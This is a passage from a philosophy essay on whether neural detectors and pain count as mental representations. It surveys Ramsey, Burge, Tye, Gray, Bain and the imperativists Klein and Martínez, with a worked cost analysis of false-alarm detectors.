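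Rupert's answer to the deeper worry is that a brain does much more with its detectors. Cells that respond to edges contribute to seeing a table, and a person who sees a table may put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep out intruders. For Rupert, a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

- it belongs to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour;
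- it helps to guide that behaviour partly because it tracks the thing the behaviour is directed at;
- its role depends on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from errors.

Suppose a unit in a woman's brain is usually active when her acquaintance John is present. It helps her say "Hi, John" and hand him the thing he asked to borrow last week. One day it leads her to greet a stranger, Tom, as John. We could say the unit means "John or Tom", which would fit everything she has done so far. Rupert compares this reading to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the quirks of the old data so closely that it predicts new data badly. If we say instead that the unit means "John" and that she made a mistake, we will probably better predict whom she greets and helps next.

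This answers Ramsey only for detectors in the right kind of system. By Rupert's standard, a nociceptor that only triggered a withdrawal reflex would probably still be a relay. A nociceptor's signals might contribute to a representation in the brain if they also affect whether a person limps, asks for help or avoids the stove next week.

Sprevak also concedes that a state can meet Dretske's conditions without being a representation, but thinks Ramsey draws the line in the wrong place. Ramsey accepts representations that work like maps. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car gets round an S-shaped road. We explain the car's success by treating the groove as a stand-in for the road. Sprevak points out that neuroscientists explain a person's success at tasks involving edges in the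 same way, by treating the activity of certain cells as a stand-in for edges. If this kind of explanation justifies talk of representation in the car, it should do so in the visual cortex too.

### Whether maps are any different

Morgan goes further and argues that map-like representations and receptors are the same thing. A map resembles its territory because there is a *homomorphism* between them, which is a mapping that preserves relations. Now let f(t) be how far the strip in a thermostat bends at temperature t. Then:

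if t₁ ≥ t₂, then f(t₁) ≥ f(t₂)

The positions of the strip preserve the order of the temperatures, so the strip is related to the temperature much as the groove is related to the road. A device with only two states can preserve order too, since a homomorphism may map many conditions to one state. Morgan compares a car's oil light with its fuel gauge. The light makes fewer distinctions, but it is just as much a measuring instrument.

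But homomorphisms are very common. A map of the New York subway might match the connections among some of the neurons in your head without representing them. Morgan therefore turns to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who also requires that causal relations sustain the match and that the system use it to guide behaviour towards the thing represented. But these requirements are very close to Dretske's. They also face Ramsey's own counterexample, because the length of a tree's shadow varies systematically with the height of the sun. The gardener who wants shade exploits this homomorphism without using it as a map. A defender of maps can answer that the gardener doesn't use the shadow to deal with the sun, but a defender of receptors can give the same answer.

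Morgan's best example is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the day. It passes both Gallistel's and Dretske's tests for being a representation. A Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness for millions of years has a clock with a period of 47 hours, which fails both tests because it tracks nothing outside the fish. But plants also have circadian clocks, and Ramsey has agreed, in correspondence with Morgan, that these might count as map-like representations. Morgan concludes that being map-like cannot be what makes a representation *mental*.

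If this is right, Ramsey has to accept that some receptors are representations or deny that the groove guiding the toy car is one. He could perhaps require more structure than an oil light has, since the car depends on how each bend in the groove relates to the next. That would exclude the simplest detectors, but it wouldn't obviously exclude a nociceptor that fires faster as the skin gets hotter.

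Another reply tries to explain why the firing pin seems such an absurd case. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi proposes that scientists speak of representations only in things they see as organisms, with goals and behaviour that promotes those goals. Few people see guns this way. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting drinks cans, is a borderline case. The more willing people are to say that Herbert is trying to find cans, the more willing they are to say that its sensors represent them. This is plausible as an account of how scientists talk, which is all Akagi intends it to be, so Ramsey could accept it and still ask whether the scientists are right.

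### Registering a stimulus and perceiving a thing

Burge distinguishes representing from merely responding by *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive something as the same while the stimulation it produces changes. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he allows that many sensory states co-vary with a stimulus and have the biological function of doing so. He calls this registering information, and he doesn't think it makes a state accurate or inaccurate.

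Size constancy shows what more he wants. The size of an object's image on the retina depends on how big the object is and how far away it is. For small angles:

visual angle (in radians) ≈ size / distance

A fly 1 cm long at a distance of 10 cm and a bird 10 cm long at a distance of 1 m take up the same visual angle, about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. The image alone doesn't determine which one is there. Burge calls this the *underdetermination problem*. A visual system has size constancy if it can usually solve this problem for size.

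Frogs have size constancy. Their feeding depends on the size of an object, not on the size of its image on the retina. Early researchers thought that certain retinal cells, which respond strongly to small dark spots, were almost solely responsible for the feeding response. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher quote Peter Schulte's summary of later experiments, which found otherwise. Frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object produces it, but respond to a large spot if a small, nearby object produces it.

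Burge holds that visual systems follow *formation principles*, regularities in how they turn patterns of light into perceptions. A frog's visual system can follow them without the frog reasoning about distances. These principles favour likely causes over unlikely ones. Tables hardly ever change shape while people walk around them, so a series of changing images produces the perception of one table with a constant shape. When an unlikely cause does produce the pattern, the perception is wrong. This explanation of error doesn't depend on whether the error harmed the animal.

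Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough. They take a mammal's shivering to have the function of indicating a drop in core body temperature. Shivering can therefore misindicate, if something triggers it in a warm mammal. Burge counts shivering as a mere response, so the possibility of misindication can't be what distinguishes perception. The remaining difference seems to be that perception concerns things further away. Burge connects this with the difference between appearance and reality, but an image on a retina is just as real as the table that causes it, and it is unclear why distance should matter.

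Adams and Maher also argue that a constancy mechanism has no standard of accuracy of its own. They think a system is answerable to a standard in its own right only if it can change what it does when it falls short. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can do this, but a window that someone says ought to be shut can't. A constancy mechanism can't do it by itself either, though it might belong to a larger system that can.

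Shivering is a hard case for Burge. His best answer is probably that vision scientists can't explain illusions without saying what the visual system gets wrong, while a physiologist can explain shivering without calling any of it inaccurate. But this answer separates the two cases by what is needed to explain them, and constancy then matters because it is where explanations in terms of error begin to be needed. That position is much closer to Ramsey's than it first appears.

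Adams and Maher begin their paper with a man who swings his net at a plastic scorpion and then sits on a real one. They say that his visual experience was inaccurate, but that it would make no sense to call the pain of the sting accurate or inaccurate. They treat the claim about pain as obvious, but anyone who thinks that pain represents damage has to deny it.

### A working detector that is usually wrong

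Burge's other argument applies to any attempt to derive accuracy from biological function. He writes that there is a "root mismatch" between representational error and the failure of a biological function. The jumpy damage detector described earlier is an example, since selection could favour it despite its false alarms. We can also calculate how inaccurate the best possible detector will be.

Suppose that a false alarm costs C, and that missing some damage costs L more than responding to it in time. If the probability of damage on the available evidence is p, the expected costs are:

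cost of staying silent = pL

cost of firing = (1 − p)C

Firing is the cheaper option when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, when:

p > C / (L + C)

If L is 100 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. At a probability of 2%, the detector should fire, even though 49 out of 50 such firings will be false alarms.

This doesn't mean that the best detector is always a bad guide. If the evidence were conclusive, it would never be wrong. The mismatch appears when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that over 10,000 moments, 100 of them with damage, a detector receives the following cues:

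| Cue | Moments | Moments with damage | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Faint | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| Moderate | 450 | 36 | 8% |
| Strong | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Here is what four different detectors would cost the animal:

| The detector fires at | Firings with damage | False alarms | Missed damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cues only | 30 | 20 | 70 | 7,020 |
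| Moderate and strong cues | 66 | 434 | 34 | 3,834 |
| Any cue | 96 | 1,904 | 4 | 2,304 |
| All times | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

The detector that minimizes the animal's losses fires at any cue, as the 1% threshold requires, and 95% of its firings are false alarms. The detector that fires only at strong cues is right more often than not when it fires. If we also count silence in the absence of damage as correct, it is right in 99% of all moments, compared with 81% for the first detector, but the animal's losses are three times as large. So if a firing means "damage", a detector that is working perfectly is wrong 95% of the times it fires.

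A defender of teleosemantics might reply that the content is "damage is likely enough to act on" rather than "damage". The detector that best balances false alarms against missed damage would then be accurate every time it fired, and the mismatch would disappear. But if the detector's own cue is what makes damage likely, a firing is true whenever the cue is present, even if a harmless lamp produced it. The detector could then be wrong only by breaking down, and its firing would be about the cue rather than about what might happen to the skin.

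The likelihood might instead be how often such cues accompany damage in the animal's surroundings. A firing would then be false where faint cues are nearly always harmless. But this requires deciding how large an area counts as the surroundings, the same problem that arose with Stich's birds and butterflies. The content would also vary with the losses assigned to each error. If the loss from missing damage were only 10, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and a firing caused by the same burn would have a different content.

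Burge's own example causes more trouble. He imagines an animal whose predator detectors go off too readily, which benefits it because all the fleeing makes it stronger and more agile. If the exercise does more good than the fleeing does harm, C is negative, and the best detector fires all the time. A signal meaning "likely enough to act on" would then always be true, even when no predator had been near for weeks, so it would no longer have much to do with predators.

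The other reply is that the content is the condition under which firing is beneficial. Papineau takes a similar view of the vervets' alarm calls. But the benefit can be judged for a policy of flinching or for a single flinch. A policy of flinching at faint cues is beneficial on average, so by that standard the content is again something like "damage is likely enough". A single flinch helps only if there is damage to prevent, so by that standard the content is simply "damage", and the detector is wrong 19 times out of 20 after all.

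The single-flinch reading is better, because it keeps the content about the skin. The mismatch remains, but the proposed explanation is that a firing's accuracy depends on whether that particular flinch had anything to prevent, while the detector's working properly depends on how it does over many occasions. Burge is therefore right that inaccuracy and malfunction are different failings, but function may still help explain what accuracy is. The exercise example remains awkward, because in that case even a flight from nothing is beneficial. The defender has to say that the response is for escaping predators, not for getting fit.

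Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, gives a similar answer in Dretske's terms. When selection recruits a state because it makes an animal flee, the state acquires the functions of both causing the fleeing and indicating whatever it was responding to. It can perform one function and fail at the other, so a false alarm can be a biological failure even if fleeing benefited the animal. Vicente notes that this would mean revising the usual account of selected functions, because indicating is not an effect that selection favoured. He adds that Burge cannot consistently object, because Burge accepts that registering states have biological functions of indicating, and the same mismatch arises for them.

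That is a good point against Burge, but Vicente's account does not quite cover the detector in the table. He requires that the state co-varied well enough with its object before selection recruited it, and that other things did not regularly set it off, but harmless cues set off this detector 1,904 times. Vicente suggests that anyone dissatisfied with Dretske's account here could turn to Millikan's, on which a state may have been mostly wrong from the start.

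### Whether co-variation could ever become content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin object to the whole attempt to build content out of indication and function. Enactivists understand the mind as an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and Hutto and Myin hold that the simplest minds have no content at all. A frog responds to flies, and selection may have shaped it to do so. In their view, the frog is directed at flies, but nothing inside it represents flies in a way that could be true or false.

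In a philosophy blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Piccinini complains that Hutto and Myin judge inner states by the standards of language. They point out that existing theories don't give these states the reference, truth and logical relations that sentences have, and they refuse to call anything less a representation. Piccinini thinks this makes the dispute "merely verbal". If Hutto and Myin reserve the word "representation" for states with all these properties, scientists can talk about "schmepresentations" and carry on as before. He also thinks the argument proves too much, because Hutto and Myin accept that language has content. They too need to explain how content arises in nature, and their argument seems to rule out any such explanation.

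Hutto and Myin both replied in the comments. Hutto denied that their standard for content was linguistic, since they count anything with conditions of satisfaction as having content. They claim that co-variation doesn't supply such conditions, even when combined with selection. Myin added that if a match between an inner state and the world already explains what an animal does, we gain nothing by supposing that the match also has content. Hutto also said that they had never offered a conclusive argument. He thinks that as long as nobody has a working theory of content, nobody can use content to rule out explanations that do without it.

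Another commenter, Cameron Buckner, answered that Dretske does have such a theory, since his account of recruitment needs only co-variation and learning, and neither is mysterious. Hutto didn't dispute the learning but denied that it turns co-variation into content. The two sides seem to agree about everything that happens in the animal and disagree about what to call it, as Piccinini had said.

Rupert reports that Hutto and Myin, more specifically, think content must include *how* something is presented, as well as what it is. Alex may refuse to get up at five in the morning to see Hesperus but be delighted to get up to see Phosphorus, not knowing that both are Venus. Co-variation with Venus can't explain the difference. Rupert replies, following Jerry Fodor, that Alex might have two inner symbols for Venus, only one of which is connected to his symbols for morning. That would explain what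 he says and does without any further kind of meaning. This reply is reasonable for Alex, though it would be odd to require anything like this of a nociceptor.

We can use the detector in the table to check whether the dispute is verbal. Both sides agree that it fired 1,904 times when there was no damage, and they agree on the disadvantages of these firings and why selection favoured the detector. One side adds that the firings were false. If nothing further follows from that, Piccinini is right. But sometimes something does follow, as when a woman discovers that she has greeted a stranger as John, apologises, and looks more carefully next time. It is hard to explain this without saying that she got something wrong.

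### Tests for something more than indication

The critics set stricter tests than Dretske's definition does, and they don't always agree on the results. Ramsey's test is explanatory use, meaning whether we lose anything by explaining what a system does without mentioning what its states are about. We lose nothing by doing this for a firing pin. The test is harder to apply to edge detectors, because Ramsey and Sprevak disagree about whether an explanation of the same cells loses anything.

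Constancy is easier to test in a laboratory. An experimenter can change either the object or the stimulation while keeping the other the same, and see which one the animal's behaviour follows. This is how researchers found that frogs respond to real size. A comparable experiment on pain would vary the signals from the nociceptors while keeping the threat to the hand constant. If the pain followed the signals, Burge would have little reason to count it as perception.

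Another test is whether a system can use a state when the thing it concerns is absent. Morgan takes this test from the philosopher Andy Clark, whose examples include a person on holiday in Rome counting the windows of their flat in New York. The groove in the toy car fails, because it does nothing unless the car is moving. The clock in a plant probably fails too. Ward (2026) proposes a related test for states that direct behaviour, which must be separable from any particular thing the system does.

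On this view, a state doesn't count as a representation just because it can occur without its usual cause. A phantom pain in a missing foot occurs without any damage to the foot, but the patient can't call it up to work something out. A cook who picks up an oven glove before touching the pan is using a state that concerns burns when nothing is burning and no nociceptor is firing. That state is a much better candidate for a representation of damage than the firing of a nociceptor, but it isn't a pain.

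## Pain as a report of bodily damage

Many philosophers once held, as Adams and Maher do, that the pain of a sting is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Richard Rorty wrote that pains "are not about anything". David Armstrong rejected this view in the 1960s, and George Pitcher did so in 1970. Both held that pain is a form of perception, so someone who feels a pain in her foot perceives her foot, much as someone who looks at an apple perceives the apple. Pitcher conceded that this "must at first appear to be an irremediably perverse position" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

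The idea that pain represents something has since become widely accepted, according to Brian Cutter's *Pain and representation*, but its supporters disagree about what the person in pain perceives. Bain (2003), in *Intentionalism and Pain*, contrasts Armstrong's suggestion that the person perceives a microscopic condition, such as the firing of nociceptors, with Pitcher's that the person perceives that something is wrong with the body part or soon will be. Most later writers speak of tissue damage or, more cautiously, of a "disturbance".

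### Pain as one of the senses

One attraction of the perceptual view is that it explains where pains are. A pain seems to be in the foot, yet there can be no pain without someone to feel it, and feelings are not located in feet. On this view, the experience is in the brain, if it is anywhere, and it is about the foot. Michael Tye, in *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, adds that the word "pain" applies both to the experience and to the quality that the experience represents as being in the foot.

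The view that pain represents bodily damage explains why a seemingly valid inference fails. If there is a pain in my fingertip, and my fingertip is in my mouth, it doesn't follow that there is a pain in my mouth. Some philosophers concluded that "in" has a special meaning here, and that a pain "in" the fingertip is just a pain caused by damage to the fingertip. Tye thinks the ordinary spatial meaning is enough. Suppose I seem to see a triangle inside a circle, and the circle is in fact inside a larger square. It doesn't follow that I seem to see a triangle inside a square, because my experience may not represent the square. In the same way, my pain represents damage in my fingertip and represents nothing about my mouth.

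On this view, pains can also be inaccurate, although many critics doubt that appearance and reality can differ in the case of pain. On Tye's account, someone with a phantom pain is hallucinating a limb, and referred pain is an illusion. A man with heart trouble may feel pain in his left arm, and without further information he would rub the arm and believe that something was wrong with it. Bain distinguishes being in pain, which is having an experience as of a body part being in a bad condition, from having a pain in a body part, which is perceiving a real body part to be in that condition. So when Nelson felt pain in a limb he had lost, he was certainly in pain, but he didn't have a pain anywhere.

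### Tye's tracking definition

None of this explains how a pain comes to be about the body in the first place. Tye's answer uses the repair to the simple causal theory that counts only the causes operating in good conditions. Gray (2019), in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*, quotes the version that Cutter and Tye published in 2011. Slightly simplified, it runs:

A state S in an individual represents that P if, under optimal conditions, the individual is in S if and only if P is true, and is in S because P is true.

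Optimal conditions are the sort that natural selection, or some similar process during the individual's development, designed the system to operate in. Cutter and Tye apply the definition to a pain in the forearm. They claim that under optimal conditions a person has this type of experience when, and only when, tissue in the forearm is damaged, and has it because of the damage. The experience therefore represents damage in the forearm. It does so even in someone who has lost the arm, because its content depends on what would cause it under optimal conditions, not on what caused it this time.

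A pain in the shin has a different location in its content because it tracks damage in a different place. Other differences in how pains feel come from further details of the damage. Tye gives several examples:

| Kind of pain | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Twinge | Mild, brief damage |
| Throbbing pain | A rapidly pulsing disorder |
| Ache | Damage inside the body, in a region without sharp boundaries |
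| Pricking pain | Damage to a tiny area at or just below the surface, with a sudden beginning and end |
| Stabbing pain | Sudden damage throughout a well-defined region shaped like something pointed |

A child can have any of these pains without knowing what tissue is. Tye compares pain with the mercury in a thermometer, whose height tracks the temperature regardless of how anyone thinks about temperature. The philosopher Murat Aydede objected that people can tell a pain from an itch without any concept of what is happening in their skin. Tye agrees, and says that the only concept they need to notice their pain is the concept of pain. He treats the claim that pain represents tissue damage as an empirical hypothesis, which nobody could establish by introspection.

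The greatest attraction of the definition is that it might help explain what it is to feel something. Tye is a strong representationalist: he thinks the way a pain feels is itself a certain kind of content. His argument starts from what philosophers call the *transparency* of experience. When I attend to a pain in my finger, I notice my finger and a quality that seems to be in it, but no further quality of the experience itself. If the quality in the finger changes from a sting to an ache, the feel of the experience changes with it. Tye thinks the best explanation is that the feel consists in representing such qualities. If he is right, and if representing is a matter of tracking, then causes and selection could explain feeling. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, attribute views of this kind to William Lycan and Fred Dretske as well as Tye.

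But the definition does not handle error as easily as the perceptual view suggests. Suppose a healthy person's nerves are connected so that trouble in the heart causes pain in the arm. The arm is undamaged, so Tye can call the pain an illusion only if conditions are not optimal. Yet the pain system may be working as it always does. Tye could reply that the system evolved to deal with injured arms, not failing hearts. But he would need evidence for this other than the pain's inaccuracy about the arm. Otherwise, "optimal" would just mean "accurate".

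### Why damage should hurt

A complete description of the damage in a foot could give its location, size and kind without explaining why it feels horrible. Some patients seem to perceive the damage without minding it. Tye describes people who had a prefrontal leucotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes, as a last resort for constant, severe pain. Afterwards they were typically cheerful and said they still had the pain but it no longer bothered them.

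Tye's reply is to add to the content. The patients represent the damage, but people with ordinary pains also represent it *as bad*. In Cutter and Tye's formula, which Martínez quotes in *Tye's new take on pain*, the content of a person's pain is roughly:

there is a bodily disturbance of type d in location l, and d is bad for this person to degree x.

Badness here is meant to be a natural property, like the rest. For Cutter and Tye, a disturbance is bad for someone if it is apt to harm them by hindering the proper functioning of their body. Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, calls this kind of view *evaluativism* and defends a version of it. Evaluativism has a simple explanation of why some pains are more unpleasant than others: I can feel one disturbance as worse for me than another, just as I can see one wall as brighter than another.

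Evaluativism also helps explain how pain gives people reasons. Bain contrasts seeing that a boulder is wide with feeling pain in a hand held in painfully hot water, though not hot enough to trigger a reflex. Seeing the boulder won't move anyone to act unless they already want to get past it. The pain seems to give a person a reason to lift her hand out without any further desire, although she may keep it there to recover a wedding ring. Bain thinks this is because she feels the state of her hand as bad, and the badness of that state is a good reason to change it.

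It is much less clear that pain *tracks* badness. Adam Pautz, commenting on Martínez's article, imagines a species whose members respond to a certain kind of cut with mild avoidance, because such cuts are usually slightly harmful. One member gets such a cut, but bacteria are about to infect it, which makes it very dangerous. The animal's pain system still produces the mild response. Pautz concludes that the cut itself produces the response, and that its harmfulness makes no difference on this occasion. The usual harmfulness of such cuts explains only why the species has a pain system that responds to them this way.

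Cutter and Tye hold that harmfulness can be a cause. They argue that a cut produces the state in an animal now because cuts of that type were harmful in the conditions under which its species evolved, and natural selection favoured the response. But this explains how the response came to exist, not what triggers it, a distinction Dretske drew with the garage door. The "because" in Tye's theory has to refer to the trigger. An evaluativist would probably do better with a theory like Millikan's, on which a signal can be about a condition that doesn't cause it.

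Martínez raises a different objection, about a patient on morphine who may correctly feel that there is a cut but fail to feel how bad it is. Martínez thinks Tye would have to say that conditions are optimal for detecting the cut but not its badness, even though the system evolved to detect cuts in conditions where cuts were bad. This objection is less damaging than it looks, because an experience can be accurate even when conditions are not optimal, just as a faulty thermometer can sometimes show the right temperature. Tye can therefore say that morphine makes conditions non-optimal for detecting either, and that the patient is still right about the cut. But he must also explain what makes one part of the experience about the cut and the other about its badness, if the two nearly always occurred together.

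### Gray's alternative to damage

Gray accepts Tye's definition but argues that Cutter and Tye have misapplied it. If someone holds a candle under your forearm, you feel pain before the flame burns you. The conditions are optimal, yet there is pain without damage. There can also be damage without pain. After you sprain an ankle, proteins bind to the nerve endings and make them more sensitive, but don't necessarily make them fire, and the ankle may hurt only when you put weight on it.

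According to Gray, an extremely intense stimulus produces the pain in both cases, and the pain represents this stimulus as bad for the person. The candle's heat is bad because it will soon burn the arm. The pressure on the ankle would normally be harmless, but it is bad for an ankle that is healing. On this account, pain is often about something acting on the body from outside. Pain is also more useful than a perception of damage would be, because it comes while there is still time to move the arm.

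Pain that continues after the candle has gone is harder for Gray to explain. He compares some of it with seeing stars after a blow to the head, which no one takes to be a perception of stars. When heat has damaged the nociceptors themselves, their firing misrepresents the arm as still under attack. The constant pain of a swollen joint may be only a side effect of healing. This makes a great deal of pain either mistaken or useless, including pain that keeps people from using a burnt hand. Gray's description of the stimulus is also strained in the case of the ankle, because a person's ordinary weight isn't extremely intense. It is only more than the ankle can bear that week. If we describe the content as "something here threatens damage", we can cover the candle and the ankle without calling either stimulus extreme, and Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, suspects that a version in terms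 of threat is the better one. (Others think that pain represents only that some bodily threat has passed a threshold.)

Gray departs from Tye more sharply over how pain feels. An aptness to harm is a disposition that depends on what our bodies are like, and Gray can't see how representing such a property could amount to the awfulness of pain. He proposes that the awfulness belongs to the experience and is how the badness of the stimulus appears to us. On his view, pain feels bad because it has a second function, to motivate us to get away. This is plausible, but Tye's theory was attractive because it promised to explain the feeling in terms of tracking, and Gray gives up that promise by making the feeling part of the explanation.

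### The messenger objection

In *Killing the messenger* (2013), Hilla Jacobson argues that strong representationalists have to regard taking painkillers as irrational. If a pain is a representation of damage, then someone who knowingly gets rid of the pain but leaves the damage as it was is like a ruler who shoots the messenger bringing news of a lost battle. Shooting the messenger is irrational because the battle is still lost. But it is sensible to take an aspirin for a toothache on the way to the dentist.

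Saying that pain also represents the damage as bad doesn't obviously explain why pain is bad. As Bain puts the objection, a visual experience of a red cube is not a red cube, so there is no reason to expect an experience that represents badness to be bad. Similarly, believing that you are seriously ill and that this is bad for you doesn't seem to make your situation worse, except through the belief's effects.

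An evaluativist could reply that pain is bad only because of its effects, such as distraction and worry. Bain rejects this with the example of Stan, who is walking barefoot along a beach at sunset and knows that he will die painlessly in a few minutes. In one version, he misses the last of the sun because he steps on a sharp stone, which hurts intensely for a moment but doesn't injure or upset him. In the other, he misses it because he turns towards a rustling in the bushes. The version with the stone seems slightly worse for him, and only the unpleasantness of the pain is left to explain why.

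In 2014 Cutter and Tye argued that an unpleasant pain is bad for people because they want not to have it. Bain finds this unsatisfying because it implies that agony would not be bad in itself for someone who did not mind it. It implies the same about babies, who may be unable to have desires about their own experiences.

Bain's own answer is that to feel damage as bad for you is itself bad for you, whether or not you want it to stop. He argues for this in two steps:

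1. The unpleasantness of a pain is bad in itself for the person who has it.
2. That unpleasantness consists in perceiving (or seeming to perceive) a state of one's body as bad.

It follows that having such a perception is bad in itself. Bain has other grounds for the second step, mainly the way pain motivates and justifies action, so his argument isn't circular. To explain why a mere belief with the same content isn't bad, he points out that judging a cube to be red doesn't feel like seeing a red cube. Any theory that identifies feelings with contents has to explain why perception feels different from judgement, and he expects the same explanation to cover pain. When we perceive things, we seem to encounter them rather than only think about them, as we do in judgement, and encountering the badness of your own injury is plausibly worse than hearing about it.

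This answers the charge of irrationality. If Bain is right about what unpleasant pain is, a person who takes an aspirin for a toothache removes something bad, even though the tooth is no better. But Bain admits that his argument doesn't explain why such a perception is bad. He replies that his critics can't explain why a frustrated desire is bad either, and that explanations of value have to stop somewhere. That seems a fair reply to those critics, but evaluativism stops at an awkward place. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, people silence it because they can't bear the noise, which is separate from the message that there is a fire. If a pain had some awful quality apart from its content, we could explain why people take painkillers in the same way. Strong representationalists rule out any such quality, so they have to say that the content itself is unbearable, even when the person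 knows it is false.

Bain holds that an unpleasant pain motivates people to deal with the damage, and that a separate desire to be rid of the unpleasantness motivates them to take painkillers. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that this view conflicts with transparency. If attending to a toothache reveals only the state of the tooth, the person can't attend to the unpleasant experience she is supposed to want to end. *Transparency About Painkillers* raises a similar objection to existing evaluativist accounts.

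Kinakin's argument is not decisive against the desire itself, because a woman can want her tooth to stop feeling like this and can form that desire by attending to her tooth. His argument is stronger when he asks how she knows that the *experience* is bad. Tye describes introspection as a reliable process that leads from awareness of the qualities in the tooth to the judgement that one is in pain. This could explain how she knows that she is in pain, but the only badness she would find by attending is in the tooth. Kinakin thinks representationalists have no good account of how she gets from there to the judgement that being in pain is bad, and Bain's two steps don't supply one, because they begin from that judgement.

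Gray thinks he can avoid the messenger objection because he holds that doctors remove pain when it no longer serves its function, and that removing it while it signals a harmful stimulus would be a mistake. But a dentist's drill is a harmful stimulus, and it is sensible for a patient to ask for an anaesthetic injection even though the pain would represent that stimulus accurately.

### Tracking damage and having content

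Tye's argument that pain represents damage has two premises, and a philosopher can accept either without the other. The first is that pain tracks damage under optimal conditions, and the second is that tracking something in this way is enough to represent it. Gray denies that pain tracks damage but agrees that it represents whatever it tracks. Ramsey or Burge could allow that pain tracks damage perfectly and still deny that this makes it a representation.

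So evidence about pain and injury can test only part of Tye's case. If healthy people often had injuries without pain, or pain without injuries, Tye would have to find something else for pain to represent, but he could keep his definition. Even if pain matched injury exactly, we would still need a reason to think that such a match amounts to content. Bain doesn't rely on the definition. He doubts that anyone yet has an acceptable account of how any perceptual experience gets its content, and he argues for evaluativism from what it explains about action. This protects him from Pautz's objection, but it leaves him without an account of how pain comes to be about the body.

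The claim that tracking is enough for content looks weak in the case of shivering, the example that Adams and Maher used against Burge. Under optimal conditions, shivering tracks a drop in core temperature, so by Tye's definition it would represent the cold, which few people believe. Tye also requires a felt content to be "poised", or ready to make a direct difference to what the creature wants, and shivering does not meet this requirement. He intends it to separate felt contents from unfelt ones, but it might also help to separate contents from mere effects. Tracking would then not be enough for content, and the mercury in Tye's thermometer would represent the temperature only for the people who read it, because a thermometer has no desires to influence.

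## Pain as a command to protect the body

Tye, Gray and Bain all think that pain describes something, though they disagree about what. *Imperativism* is the view that pain has the content of a command. When a woman with a sprained ankle stands up and it hurts, the content of her pain, on this view, is a command to keep her weight off the ankle, whether or not the pain also carries information about a ligament. Colin Klein, Richard Hall and Manolo Martínez developed versions of this view independently at about the same time. Like Tye, they hold that how an experience feels depends on its content, but they deny that all content is descriptive.

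Klein thinks pain is like hunger, thirst, itch and breathlessness, which keep the body in working order by making its owner act. Hunger gets people to eat, but they learn little from it about the state of their blood. Klein notes that a build-up of carbon dioxide, not a lack of oxygen, causes the feeling of suffocation, so people can know what to do from the feeling without knowing what is wrong. Likewise, if his lower back starts to hurt while he is lifting weights, he may not know whether he has injured it, is about to injure it or is only tired, but he has no doubt that he should stop.

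### What would satisfy the command

A command's *satisfaction conditions* are met when what it demands has come about. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, gives the example "Open the door!", which is satisfied when the door is open. Some philosophers would say that "Sam will play it again" and "Play it again, Sam!" have the same content and differ only in what the speaker does with it. Martínez replies that John can tell Smith to go to the store without telling Smith that he will go, which suggests that the command and the statement have different contents. This disagreement matters little for the case of pain.

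Imperativists disagree about what the command is. In a summary of his book *What the Body Commands*, Klein (2015), in *Imperativism*, gives it this form:

Keep B from E (with priority P)!

Klein thinks that a pain is a command to keep a body part (B) from a type of action (E), with a ranking (P) of how urgent the command is. The pain of a sprain is a command to keep the ankle from bearing weight, and the pain of a burn is a command to keep a patch of skin from contact. B accounts for where a pain seems to be, P accounts for how intense it is, and B, E and P together account for differences in how pains feel. Klein is a "pure" imperativist, which means he thinks that pain has no other content.

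According to Martínez, the command is "Don't have this bodily disturbance!", which he words in *Pain as Reasons* as an order to see to it that the damage does not exist. Like a desire, the command specifies a result but not how to achieve it. For example, Martínez's desire for his wife's basketball team to win might lead him to buy new balls for training or to cheer, but it doesn't require either. As a "hybrid" imperativist, he thinks that the command accounts only for the painfulness of pain, and that pain also has a sensory part that describes the damage.

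Martínez made two objections to Klein's earlier (2007) account, in which pains forbid actions. First, a headache doesn't seem to forbid anything in particular, and Klein had listed headaches and menstrual cramps as problem cases. Second, the pain of a broken ankle makes it appropriate to let a doctor press on the ankle, but a command to keep pressure off the ankle could never make that appropriate.

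The second objection is weaker than it looks. The ankle hurts more when the doctor presses on it, and the patient has to hold still in spite of the pain. That is what we would expect if the pain were a command to keep pressure off and she had a better reason to allow it. Headaches remain a difficulty for Klein, because it is hard to say what a person with a headache should keep her head from. But Martínez's command has the opposite fault of being too easy to satisfy, since amputating the foot would also get rid of the disturbance. Coninx, in *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020), argues that imperativists can't specify any command that meets their own criteria of necessity and sufficiency. (The command would also have to differ from those of itch and hunger.)

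### Pain without injury, and why pain hurts

Pain without injury is less of a problem for imperativists than for Tye. Gray's candle hurts the forearm before burning it, so the pain would be false if it meant "damage". But a command to move the arm is good whether the arm is already burnt or only about to burn.

Phantom pains seem to be wrong about something, though many people feel that a pain can't be right or wrong. Klein explains this by comparing a phantom pain to the order "Close the door!" in a room with no doors. The order presupposes something false but isn't itself false. Martínez instead argues that the sensory part of a phantom pain may misrepresent the missing limb, but the unpleasant part is a command, so it can't be a hallucination. He thinks this is why we don't tell these patients that they only seem to be in pain.

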